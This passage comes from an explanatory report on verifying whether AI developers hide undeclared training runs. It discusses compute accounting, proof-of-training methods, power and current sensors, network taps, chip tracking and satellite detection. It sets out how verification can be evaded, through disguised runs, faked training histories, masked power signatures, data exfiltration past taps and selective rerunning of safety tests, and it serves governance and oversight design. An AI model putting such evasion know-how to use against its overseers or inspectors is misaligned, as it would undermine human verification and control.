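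Reconciling the accounts every month doesn't solve this. A million chips do about 10^27 FLOP in a month, so a 5 percent residual is only 5 × 10^25 FLOP, but a hidden run can continue into the next month and use that month's residual too.

### How much could the chips have done?

Counting chips and hours is easier than estimating utilization. According to Baker and colleagues, utilization can range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the work, the hardware and the quality of the engineering, and there is no simple way to deduce it from physical measurements.

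One proposed solution is to count chip-hours and assume that the developer did its declared work efficiently. In the first example, the 100,000 chips have 876 million chip-hours in a year. If the inspector assumes 40 percent utilization, the declared 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP take 833 million chip-hours, which leaves 43 million unexplained. But if the engineers actually reached 50 percent, the declared work took only 667 million. The other 209 million would be enough for 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP, or nearly four threshold runs, and the inspector would have noticed only a fifth of those chip-hours.

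To be safe, she could assume 50 percent utilization. Then an honest developer that reached only 40 percent would seem to have 209 million unexplained chip-hours, almost a quarter of its total. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming the best utilization achievable in practice and giving developers technical help to reach it. That might suit a treaty between governments, but American companies that compete on efficiency would probably not welcome the help.

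The residual also depends on which operations the inspector counts. The usual formula of six FLOP per weight per token includes two for the first pass through the model, in which it makes its predictions. To save memory, engineers often discard intermediate results from that pass and calculate them again later, which raises the total to as much as eight. An inspector who managed to measure every operation and compared the total with the formula could find a residual of 25 percent at a developer that had declared everything.

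A dishonest developer could instead exaggerate its declared work to make the residual look smaller. It might claim to have run the same job twice, or submit code full of useless calculations that it never performed. Inspectors could search for duplicate jobs and ask for intermediate results, but Baker and colleagues expect useless calculations to be harder to detect.

### Where independent figures could come from

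At least one side of the account should come from someone other than the developer.

| Record | Who keeps it | What it shows | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud invoices | Cloud companies | Chip-hours rented | Covers one supplier, and not what the chips did |
| Chip sales | Chipmakers | Number and type of chips delivered | The buyer may not be the user |
| Electricity bills | Utilities and data center owners | Whether a site was running | Converts only roughly into FLOP |
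| Company accounts | The developer, with a financial auditor | Total spending on computing | No individual runs |
| Scheduler logs | The developer or its cloud company | Each job, with its chips and hours | The developer may be able to alter them |

Cloud invoices are probably the most useful outside record, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, but little of this information is public. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, points out that the prospectus of SpaceX, one of Anthropic's suppliers, gives a price of $1.25 billion a month for capacity in two clusters of data centers. Anthropic's larger deals with Google and Amazon appear in those companies' filings only as part of a total. A regulator with the power to demand invoices would see more than the public can.

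Chip sales help establish how much computing exists. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter, twice the previous quarter's figure. The type of chip also matters. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) notes that one TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so an inspector who counted each TPUv7 as one H100 would miss more than half of the capacity.

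OpenAI has disclosed that it had about 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains how to convert such a figure into chips, using the power that each kind of Nvidia chip needs in a typical server and the mix of chips Nvidia sold that year. The resulting estimate has a 90 percent range of 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents. At 40 percent utilization, the difference between the two ends of that range is enough computing for about 118 threshold runs a year. The estimate is too rough even to establish whether OpenAI had more computing than Google DeepMind, so an inspector couldn't use it to reconcile OpenAI's computing with its declared runs.

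Company accounts are more precise, but they are in dollars. Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investor research page that draws on the company's prospectus. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert between FLOP and dollars with this formula:

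cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

At the study's assumed price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour and utilization of 15 to 35 percent for pretraining, a run of 10^26 FLOP on its H800 chips would cost between about $120 million and $560 million, or 1 to 6 percent of Anthropic's bill for that quarter. Prices also change. Anthropic attributed a fall in its margins that quarter mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term computing, which presumably bought fewer chip-hours per dollar. And a financial auditor would have no reason to object to a hidden run, because the company did spend the money on computing.

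Only the log of a scheduler, the program that assigns work to chips, covers individual jobs. It can record who ran what, on how many chips and for how long. The developer often controls this log, but an inspector can add up its chip-hours and compare the total with the cloud companies' invoices. If someone has deleted a large job, the log's total will be lower than the invoiced total.

### What developers say they use it for

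Outsiders have a rough idea of how much of a developer's computing its declared runs should account for. Denain and Wu compared what three companies spent on computing for research and development with the estimated cost of the final training runs that produced their released models.

| Company | Period | Computing for R&D | Share spent on final runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
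| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, generating synthetic data, and models that the companies never released. The shares are uncertain, especially MiniMax's, which falls to about 12 percent without its video models. They are also shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP, because chips tend to be busier during a final run than during experiments.

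Serving users takes up much of the remaining budget. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI divided its computing about equally between research and service in 2025. Using press reports, it estimated that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and $2.7 billion for service that year. The balance may since have moved toward research. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that service accounted for less than a third of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026.

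A declaration that covered only released models would therefore leave most research computing unexplained, even at an honest company. Developers would have to declare experiments too, although no law requires it. But even a developer that declared all its experiments could hide the run that used their results. Denain and Wu observe that if most of the spending goes to finding out what works, anyone who already knows can repeat the result for a fraction of the cost. They are writing about competitors, but the point applies most strongly to the developer itself, which knows its own findings best.

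### Checking that the declared work took place

If a developer's declared runs account for almost all of its computing, it could only have hidden a run by declaring it as something else. The declaration would then contain a false entry, which inspectors can look for by rerunning parts of the declared jobs.

The basic methods began with proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021. The developer keeps checkpoints, and the verifier repeats the training between some of them. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed connecting this to the hardware. Each chip would occasionally log a hash of the weights it was working on, and the developer would keep a record of every training run. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and ask which run each logged hash belonged to. The developer would have to produce weights that matched the hash and let inspectors repeat part of the training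 to show that the declared run had led to those weights.

Shavit's approach avoids the problem of percentage errors because inspectors check the logs of a sample of chips instead of estimating utilization. A hidden run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 32,000 chips for 90 days. If the fleet had a million chips, that would be 3.2 percent of them, and a random sample of 100 would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one that had worked on the run. For a run of 10^25 FLOP on 3,200 chips, a sample of about 940 would give a 95 percent chance. But the chips have to keep logs that their owner cannot alter or block, and inspectors have to be able to sample from the whole fleet.

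A developer might also invent a training history that leads to the right weights. Repeating the training shows that a declared history could have produced the weights, but the verifier also wants to know that no one could have made up such a history without doing the work. In 2023, Choi and colleagues addressed this with a method called proof-of-training-data. They proposed that the initial weights and the order of the data should be verifiably random, so that the developer can't choose them to suit a false story. They also used the fact that models remember recent training data best. If a checkpoint shows no sign of having memorized the text it was supposedly just trained on, something is wrong with the record.

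Sampling works well if much of a record is false. If the developer faked a tenth of the intervals between the 540 checkpoints of the 90-day run, an inspector who repeats 28 intervals at random has about a 95 percent chance of choosing a fake one. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, however, repeating 28 full intervals would keep about 1,700 chips busy for 90 days, so she would probably repeat only a short piece of each. The developer might also have joined two genuine runs, with a single false interval at the join. Her 28 repetitions would then have about a 5 percent chance of finding it. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend checking every interval with tests that need less computing, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights.

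They worry more about dishonest code. A developer could submit a "training" program that actually copies finished weights hidden in the data. The program would give the same result every time an inspector ran it. One defense is to require the code to have the normal structure of training, with separate parts that make predictions, measure errors and adjust the weights, which leaves fewer places to hide a trick. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that researchers had done only limited experiments on the defenses against false histories.

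Software can now do some of the record-keeping. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a working system that accepts a training job from an engineer, runs it and produces a signed list of hashes of the job's inputs and outputs. A verifier can later upload a dataset or a model to check whether it matches the one on the list. Sacra reports that in November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype for proving that an output came from a particular model without revealing the weights. Anthropic has no plans to deploy it.

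Both tools help with correctness, but neither can reveal a job that an engineer ran without using the tool, so inspectors would still have to show that the recorded jobs filled the chips' time. The hardware would also have to confirm which chips were idle, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes. Otherwise, a developer with a million chips could claim that 7 percent of its capacity was idle, as in Larsen and Dean's example, and have room for almost nine hidden threshold runs.

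Cankaya goes further in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, arguing that totals are too coarse to stop anyone who wants to cheat. Cankaya proposes attaching devices to the network to record the work as it happens. The verifier would at first receive only hashes of the records, and would later demand the full records behind a random few. The developer could not alter the records without breaking the match with their hashes, and would not know in advance which ones the verifier would choose. Cankaya argues that the verifier needs to catch a cheat only once, so a developer who wants to stay hidden must evade every check. But a faulty chip can also cause a mismatch, so the two sides need an agreed procedure for investigating one before anybody makes accusations. Cankaya hopes the system will cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally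 less than 1 percent. Nobody has yet shown that it works at full scale.

Most of this research assumes rival governments that won't let each other see their code. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that more access can make up for missing technology, since inspectors who are allowed to read the code can look at what the chips are running. A national regulator could give its inspectors that access by law, and they could start with scheduler logs and cloud invoices without waiting for new chips.

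### Runs disguised as ordinary work

Most experiments involve training, so a developer could hide a large run by dividing it into a hundred pieces and logging each as an experiment. Each piece would have to start from the weights that the previous one produced. If the log includes hashes of the weights that every job loaded and saved, an inspector can use them to link the pieces and add up their FLOP.

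Scher and Thiergart also favor a physical solution. Inspectors could divide a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group but only slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry text to and from users, but not the constant exchange of data that training across many groups normally requires. At the speeds in the example, 128 chips do about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, less than a sixtieth of the threshold. A few percent of unexplained computing in these groups would then matter much less, because it could not easily be combined into one run. But the restriction would hamper services that handle images or video, and better methods of training over slow connections could defeat it.

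Reinforcement learning is harder to check because utilization is low and the model spends much of the time attempting tasks, which is the same kind of computation as serving users. Suppose a developer declares 100 million chip-hours of reinforcement learning at a plausible utilization of 5 percent, or 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If it secretly used those chips for pretraining at 35 percent utilization, it performed 1.26 × 10^26 FLOP. An inspector could repeat a sample of the declared work on similar chips and time it. If a job took ten chip-hours when the developer had claimed seventy, the developer would have to explain the difference. But the model generates its own training data as it learns, so the developer can't commit to a random order for the data in advance, which removes one of the better defenses against false training histories. Baker and colleagues think inspectors might instead check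 how the model generated the data.

A developer could also disguise training as service to users. Customers' payments provide a rough independent check on how much computing that service required. Anthropic charges $10 for a million output tokens from Claude Sonnet 5.5, so $1 billion of sales would be 10^14 tokens. At two FLOP per weight per token, producing them would take 2 × 10^26 FLOP for a model with a trillion weights, but only 10^26 for a model half that size. Anyone who doesn't know the model's size could therefore be wrong by 10^26 FLOP, enough for a whole threshold run, for every billion dollars of revenue. An auditor who knows the size could make a much closer estimate.

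More efficient training makes this reconciliation harder. According to Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026, most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10^26 FLOP to train. A threshold that covers such models would have to be lower, like the 10^25 FLOP that Anthropic recommends. If the developer had a million chips, an inspector would have to account for more than 99.9 percent of the computing to rule out a single undeclared run of that size by subtraction, and no plausible estimate of utilization is that accurate. At that scale, subtraction can expose only very large omissions, and inspectors would have to rely on complete job records and random checks to find smaller ones.

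### Computing in other companies' books

Renting makes it harder to know whether the list of chips is complete. A developer can rent from several cloud companies, and cloud companies also sell access to models such as Claude on their own platforms. Unless the companies agree on who reports that computing, it may be counted twice or not at all.

To find computing rentals that a developer hasn't mentioned, an inspector could ask every large cloud company for a list of its biggest customers, without saying which developer she was investigating. She could then check whether each large rental matches a declaration, including rentals by affiliates and unfamiliar companies.

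A developer's declared runs could account for all the computing it reports, and it could still have done a run of 10^26 FLOP on chips rented through another company or in a data center that no inspector knew about. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most computing together probably used less than half. Given the size of OpenAI's fleet, that share implies a world total of roughly 12 to 17 million H100-equivalents. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need 0.2 or 0.3 percent of them for 90 days.

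## Can sensors, satellites or chip records reveal undeclared training?

Whoever keeps job logs and invoices can leave things out of them, but chips draw current and give off heat whether or not anyone keeps records. Inspectors could measure these effects in a data center they know about to check what the chips are doing. To find an undeclared data center, they would have to look for what it needs, mainly chips, electricity and cooling.

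### How much computing does an electricity meter rule out?

A meter on a chip's power cable can place only a loose limit on how much computing took place, because the energy each operation uses varies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the energy per operation on an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, and got values from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The values differ mainly because of the number format, as arithmetic on short, imprecise numbers takes much less energy than arithmetic on long ones. The numbers being multiplied and the chip's voltage also affect energy use. The operator controls all of these factors, and a meter outside the chip records only the total energy.

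Suppose an inspector has confirmed by other means that the declared work took place, and in which number format. The energy reading then limits any additional, hidden work as follows:

hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × uncertainty in their energy cost + uncertainty in the chip's overhead) ÷ lowest energy cost of a hidden operation

On the A100, declared work in a common 16-bit format used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation, and a hidden operation could use as little as 0.51. The overhead, which is the power the chip draws without computing anything, varied by about 41 watts. A busier chip uses more energy that the inspector can't account for, but it also has less free time for hidden work. In the worst case, declared work takes up 42 percent of the chip's capacity, and the inspector can't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's full capacity in the declared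 format. The figure can exceed 1 because the chip runs faster in a shorter format.

That is a ceiling, and it assumes that every uncertainty favors the cheat at once. In experiments, Kimpson and colleagues managed hidden work of 0.41 times capacity while using no more energy than an honest run, so the true limit for this chip lies somewhere between 0.41 and 1.16. More knowledge, or more assumptions, would lower the ceiling:

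| What the inspector knows or assumes (each row keeps everything above it) | Hidden work she can't exclude, relative to capacity |
| --- | --- |
| The total energy, the amount of declared work and its number format | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it on her own chips, and the original chip's clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden operations cost at least as much as those in a language-model layer that the researchers tested in two configurations | 0.071 |
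| The chip was already loaded and warm, so its overhead was never that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

Re-running the declared work helps very little unless the inspector also knows the clock speed. Without it, the ceiling stays at about 1, and no method of observing the clock from outside is ready for use. The fall to 0.071 depends on an assumption about what a cheating developer would want to run. The least demanding operations in the laboratory computed nothing useful, so real training can reasonably be expected to demand more, but tests of one layer from one model don't establish a minimum for all useful work.

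Even 0.059 of peak capacity is a lot of computing in a large fleet. The 100,000 chips in the last section's example have a peak capacity of about 3.15 × 10^27 operations a year, so the same ceiling would leave room for 1.9 × 10^26 operations, nearly two training runs at California's threshold. The ceiling may not apply to a fleet, because Kimpson and colleagues measured single chips using the chips' own sensors and have no formula yet for a building full of chips behind one meter. An electricity total can support a developer's job records but can't replace them.

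### Does training have a recognizable pattern?

Total energy use doesn't show how power draw varies over time, a pattern that differs between training and serving users. When thousands of chips train a model together, they all alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, and the building's power draw rises and falls with them. Serving users produces no such regular cycle, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

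*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, by the same three researchers, uses simulated power data to test whether a meter outside the operator's control could detect this cycle at a site that is supposed to be serving users. For each five-minute stretch, the software searches for a cycle whose speed may drift, as it does in real training when chips overheat or network links slow down. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the software detected at least 96 percent of training runs, with false alarms in 1 percent of the stretches that contained no large run. The meter needed only to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second.

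The simulation also tested eight ways of hiding the cycle, most of which achieved little. The most effective hid training in 73 percent of the five-minute stretches. But a frontier run lasts for weeks, and when the researchers combined a whole day's evidence, they still detected 87 percent of 200 such runs. Watching for longer would not have revealed 25 of the 200. In a trial with a small model, this method of hiding needed 93 percent more computation to reach the same quality, so a developer that used it would have to account for nearly twice as much computing.

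False alarms would probably be manageable. In a simulation of one day, the test raised three false alarms across 2,000 sites that had nothing to hide. At that rate, a verifier who ran a new test every day at each of the 75 sites in Epoch AI's public catalogue, *AI Data Centers*, would have to investigate a false alarm about once every nine days.

These rates depend on how closely the simulation resembles a real data center. The researchers based their model of training on published measurements, but they built their own model of power use during service to users and have not checked it against real readings. Companies do not share measurements of whole facilities. The software also detects regular cycles in power use whatever their cause, and bulk processing jobs or a chip's own power controls can produce them too. It is much less useful for checking a company like OpenAI or Anthropic, which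 trains models all the time and is allowed to, because a regular cycle at its main training site would be expected. The test suits a site whose owner says that it only serves users.

### Sensors on individual chips

A sensor closer to the chip picks up much more detail. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) put a current probe on the power supply of a single chip and made 1,610 recordings of seventeen AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Software that had learned from labeled examples told training from other work with 97 percent accuracy. Its detection rate fell to between 48 and 88 percent against one kind of disguised training, but a second test raised it to at least 98 percent. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) achieved 98 percent using only the readings that Nvidia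 chips already report about themselves once a second. This fell to as little as 43 percent for the hardest disguised work. The readings also come from hardware that the operator controls.

Software of this kind does worst against tricks that its makers didn't foresee. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, therefore built software that learns the pattern of the declared work and flags everything else. Kimpson clamped a probe to the supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip trained a small model, served it or sat idle. The software learned only from the declared work, which was serving and idling. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways it had never encountered. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden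 within service to users, with a median delay of three seconds.

In Kimpson's test, the probe raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, probes on 100,000 chips would raise more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. The verifier could instead put probes on a random sample. As the last section showed, 100 chips chosen from a million would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one that had worked on a threshold run, but they would still produce about 11 false alarms an hour. The real rate could be much higher, because the chip was idle for most of the test and served users for only 29 minutes, which is too short to rule out six false alarms an hour per chip. A large hidden run would set off alarms on many chips at once, which should help distinguish it from chance false alarms, but Kimpson tested only one chip and so could not check this.

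The method depends on an honest recording of the declared work, made on the operator's own chips. If the recording omits some legitimate kind of work, the alarm sounds whenever the chip does that work, and the verifier will soon notice the problem. But if the operator trained a model during the recording, the software can miss hidden training afterward. Kimpson therefore recommends that the verifier witness the recording, spread it over several days, and later run some known training to check that the alarm sounds. One faulty monitor that raised no alarm on any of the declared work flagged only 0.17 percent of the known training, whereas a working one flagged all of it.

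An alarm shows only that a chip did something undeclared. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in nuclear inspection, which requires the inspector to ask questions but doesn't prove a violation.

### Network taps

A network tap is a device that copies or records the data passing through a cable. Chips that train a model together exchange enormous amounts of data, so taps inside a data center could show what the chips were working on. According to Baker and colleagues, taps on individual chips would reveal the most but would have to handle terabytes a second, while taps between servers are easier to install but reveal less.

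*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping only the cables that connect a data center to the outside world. A device on those cables would send the verifier only hashes of the traffic, as in Cankaya's other proposal, and a secure facility would check that the declared work accounts for the data behind a random sample of them. If the operator had misreported 0.1 percent of the records, 3,200 checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record, regardless of the amount of traffic. Optical splitters would let both the operator and the verifier watch the device, so neither would have to trust a chip that the other had supplied.

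Taps in this position are supposed to stop the operator from getting a secretly trained model out of the building, not to detect the training run. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that in the worst case about 40 megabits a second could still leave unnoticed, enough to carry out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Better methods of repeating a model's computations exactly could reduce this, perhaps almost to zero. But an operator could also use the model inside the building and send out only the answers to a few important questions, which take up very little data. Taps are also useless if data can leave by another route. According to MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, they must intercept all or almost all communication with the chips. Cankaya and colleagues had not yet built the device when they published the design.

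### Tracking the chips

Meters and taps can't help at a site that inspectors don't know about. One way to find such a site is to track chips from the factory. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI chips, and only three companies make the fast memory they need. A registry could therefore record every new chip at the factory and each later sale or transfer until somebody reports the chip destroyed.

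Researchers can already identify the owners of most frontier AI chips without a registry. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million such chips to specific companies. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming a company, which leaves about 3.4 million with smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think more work could reduce the number of untraced chips to roughly a million. A million chips could still do about 30 training runs of 10^26 FLOP at the same time, since each run occupies about 32,000 chips for 90 days.

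Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI had located the buildings housing only about 15 percent of the 20.2 million, though it looked only for large sites. Some researchers therefore want a way to verify where chips are. A server at a known location would send the chip a coded request and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within ten milliseconds can't have come from more than 1,500 kilometers away. This method could show that a chip had left the country, but would rarely identify the building it was in.

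Scher and Thiergart warn that operators could probably fool such a system, because today's chips are not secure enough against tampering. Chips without suitable firmware can't take part, so a registry with location checks would take years to cover most of the world's computing. Once it did, the authorities would also know that something was wrong if thousands of registered chips stopped replying.

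### Looking for buildings

Large data centers are hard to hide from satellites because of their cooling. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that analysts can recognize the huge chillers in satellite images and estimate a site's capacity by combining the images with building permits and hardware specifications. The smaller a site is, the more it looks like an ordinary building. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's description of each site and the time it would need for a training run, again at 10^15 FLOP per second and 40 percent utilization.

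| Chips (H100 or equivalent) | Power | Cooling equipment | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Time for 10^25 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for so small a building | 289 days | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 8 years | 289 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-meter container | 79 years | 8 years |

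Satellites reliably reveal sites above about 10 megawatts. In the one public test that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, image-recognition software found every data center above that size and missed all four below it. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better. Still, this limit makes satellites much more useful for detecting runs at California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP than at Europe's threshold of 10^25. A site too small for satellites to find reliably would need more than nine months for a run of 10^26 FLOP. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes 90 days on about 3,200 chips, which draw about 3 megawatts. If lawmakers lower the threshold to keep up with more efficient training, satellites will miss more of the runs it covers.

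Public catalogues miss many larger sites too. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI, which publishes one such catalogue, said that many data centers are below 100 megawatts and that together they could hold a significant amount of AI computing. A 100-megawatt site has room for about 100,000 chips and could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a month. Epoch AI added that even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal who uses it, because rental agreements are sometimes secret. Regulators can use an image to confirm that a site exists, but they would still have to ask the owner who the tenants are.

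Infrared images can also help show whether a data center is running. Scher and Thiergart note that a working data center stays at nearly the same temperature all day because its chips run constantly. At sea, satellites have tracked warm water from a 5,900-megawatt Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 kilometers, but that water enters the sea at the surface. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) predicts that infrared images would reveal much less about a data center on the seabed. It suggests listening for the data center and watching for the ships and equipment needed to install it.

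Electricity records could reveal sites that satellites miss, because data centers use power at a nearly constant rate day and night. Using the auditor's method of tracing, an inspector could start from a utility's list of customers with large, steady demand and check that every data center on it is registered. This looks feasible for sites above 10 megawatts. One estimate from 2023 puts the number of data centers above that size at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, though this is probably too low, and the inspector would also have to exclude factories and cryptocurrency mines. With a threshold of 0.1 megawatts, there would be millions of customers to check.

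All these estimates are for sites that nobody has tried to conceal. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if the owner does try, inspectors can't rule out a hidden site with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, although one with 100,000 would be difficult to hide.

### Training at many small sites

The table assumes that a run happens in one place, as it usually does because the chips have to exchange so much data. But researchers have developed training methods that need much less communication, which would allow a developer to spread a run across many small sites connected over the ordinary internet. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) simulated how far a developer could get this way in about two years. No site in the simulation has more computing power than 16 H100 chips, the lowest limit proposed for compulsory registration.

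| Size of run (FLOP) | Cost of hardware | Number of sites | Equivalent ordinary run (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 | $1.6 million | 2 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | $31 million | 34 | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 | $3.8 billion | 4,706 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The last column gives the compute that an efficient run in a single data center would need to produce an equally good model. For the largest run, this is only about a fifth of the nominal compute, so a developer would spend $3.8 billion on a model that a competitor could train openly with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Rahman considers the extra cost unattractive at present. The run of 10^25 FLOP is more worrying, because the EU presumes that a model trained with that much compute poses systemic risk, and many companies could afford the $31 million cost.

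The simulation extrapolates far beyond published training runs. The largest published run of this kind that Rahman found used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a two-hundredth of the largest run in the table, and the experiments behind the efficiency estimates were even smaller. Rahman thinks the general conclusion is robust but the exact figures above 10^26 FLOP are very uncertain. Some of the simulation's assumptions favor the developer, namely that the developer has enough good training text and can keep the operation going for up to two years.

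Rahman rated six countermeasures, both against private groups and against states. Monitoring internet traffic rated very low against both. A chip registry with location checks rated best, with a high rating against private groups and a medium one against states, partly because spreading a run over many sites takes more chips in total. Programs that reward whistleblowers rated high against private groups and low against states. Short-notice inspections rated medium against both, and Rahman noted that finding a single site could expose the others. Registration rules could limit the memory at an unregistered site as well as its computing speed. The memory limit would raise the cost of a run of 10^25 FLOP by about half and require roughly five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. Rahman rejected capping internet speeds because, although it would work against private groups, it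 would slow everyone else's connections.

Rahman concludes that no technical measure is enough alone, but that a registry, whistleblowers, inspections and ordinary intelligence work could together make such operations detectable again. A company with 34 sites would need people to buy, install and repair the equipment at each one, and a company with 4,706 would need a large workforce that kept quiet for two years.

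### A company or a rival state?

How useful these methods are depends on who might be hiding something.

| Method | Company under domestic law | Rival state under a treaty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purchase, customs and rental records | Regulator can demand them | The state controls its own records |
| Chip registry and location checks | Possible as a condition of sale | Needs the cooperation of the countries that make the chips |
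| Electricity records | Regulator can get them from utilities | Needs the state's cooperation |
| Satellite images | Helpful, seldom essential | Work without anyone's consent |
| Inspections | Possible under a statute or a warrant | Only as the treaty allows |
| Power sensors and network taps | Mostly a check on the developer's logs | Useful if neither side will show the other its code |

Records are the better tool for detecting undeclared training by a company. A firm that secretly bought 10,000 chips would have to deal with a supplier, a landlord, a utility and a bank, all of which keep their own records and have little reason to lie for it. Rahman expects private purchases large enough for a frontier run to be easy to detect in a market economy, much as banks detect customers who split up payments to avoid reporting rules. Legal authority is a bigger obstacle than technology. The American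 reporting rule that lapsed in 2025 would have required owners to register clusters of about 100,000 H100 chips or more, ten times the smallest size that satellites can usually find, and no comparable rule has replaced it.

A large developer also has little reason to build a secret site. As the last section showed, a 5 percent gap in the accounts of a million chips leaves room for six threshold runs in known data centers. A national regulator would therefore learn more from job logs and invoices than from satellites. It could still use a few power meters at sites that supposedly only serve users, as a check that doesn't depend on the company's records.

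A government that wanted to hide a training run from a rival state could order its utilities and customs officers to help. The rival would have to rely on satellites, spies and whatever inspections the two had agreed on. There is a precedent for such inspections in a treaty that took effect in 2011, which let the United States and Russia each make 18 short-notice visits a year to the other's nuclear facilities. Such visits work best if the inspectors already know where to go. At known sites, power sensors and network taps might let each side check the other without reading its code, but so far the evidence for them comes from single chips, simulations and designs on paper. Inspectors would also need to rule out unknown sites, since a hidden building with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in one to ten months.

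## Why does silence about test results tell outsiders so little?

A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours at the speeds assumed earlier, but testing the finished model can take four chip-hours. Suppose a developer gives 300 tasks to a model with a trillion weights, and the model writes 10,000 tokens on each. At two FLOP per weight per token, the whole test takes 6 × 10^18 FLOP, about a seventeen-millionth of the training run. No satellite or electricity meter would detect the test, and readings from a sensor on the chip would look like those from serving a customer.

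Tests that take few resources to run are also easy to repeat. Suppose a test flags a dangerous model 80 percent of the time. A developer that runs it once on such a model has a 20 percent chance of a reassuring result. If the developer runs five versions of the test and reports only the most reassuring result, the chance rises to 67 percent, and with ten versions to 89 percent, assuming the results are independent. This can happen without anyone lying, because the reported result is genuine and the staff may sincerely believe they set up the earlier attempts badly.

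Researchers can vary many parts of a test. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists the choice of model, the wording of instructions, the settings that control how random the answers are, and the choice of what to report. It warns that researchers can work through the combinations, deliberately or not, until they get the result they want. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which examines how the software around a model affects its safety scores, identifies 29 such choices. Even with only two options for each, there would be about 537 million versions of one test. The scoring method alone could create an apparent safety effect or reverse it.

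### When silence is bad news

Outsiders can sometimes infer a result they haven't seen, and the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each explained how in 1981. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) imagines a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. He can withhold any of them but can't misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can check. If reporting costs nothing and the buyer can tell when data is missing, the buyer should assume the worst about the missing data, so the salesman does best to reveal everything.

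Suppose five developers ran the same safety test and scored 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where 5 is the safest. Everyone knows that all five ran the test, but customers don't know which developer got which score. If none of them publishes, customers will assume that each scored the average, 3. The developers with 4 and 5 can do better by publishing. Customers then know that the remaining three average 2, so the developer with 3 publishes as well. The last two average 1.5, so the one with 2 publishes too. Customers can then infer that the last developer scored 1, even if it stays silent.

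Economists call this process unraveling. With unraveling, regulators could leave disclosure to the developers as long as customers were suspicious enough. The argument assumes everyone knows the silent party has the information, as Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) point out in *Disclosure and Choice*.

### When nobody knows whether there was a test

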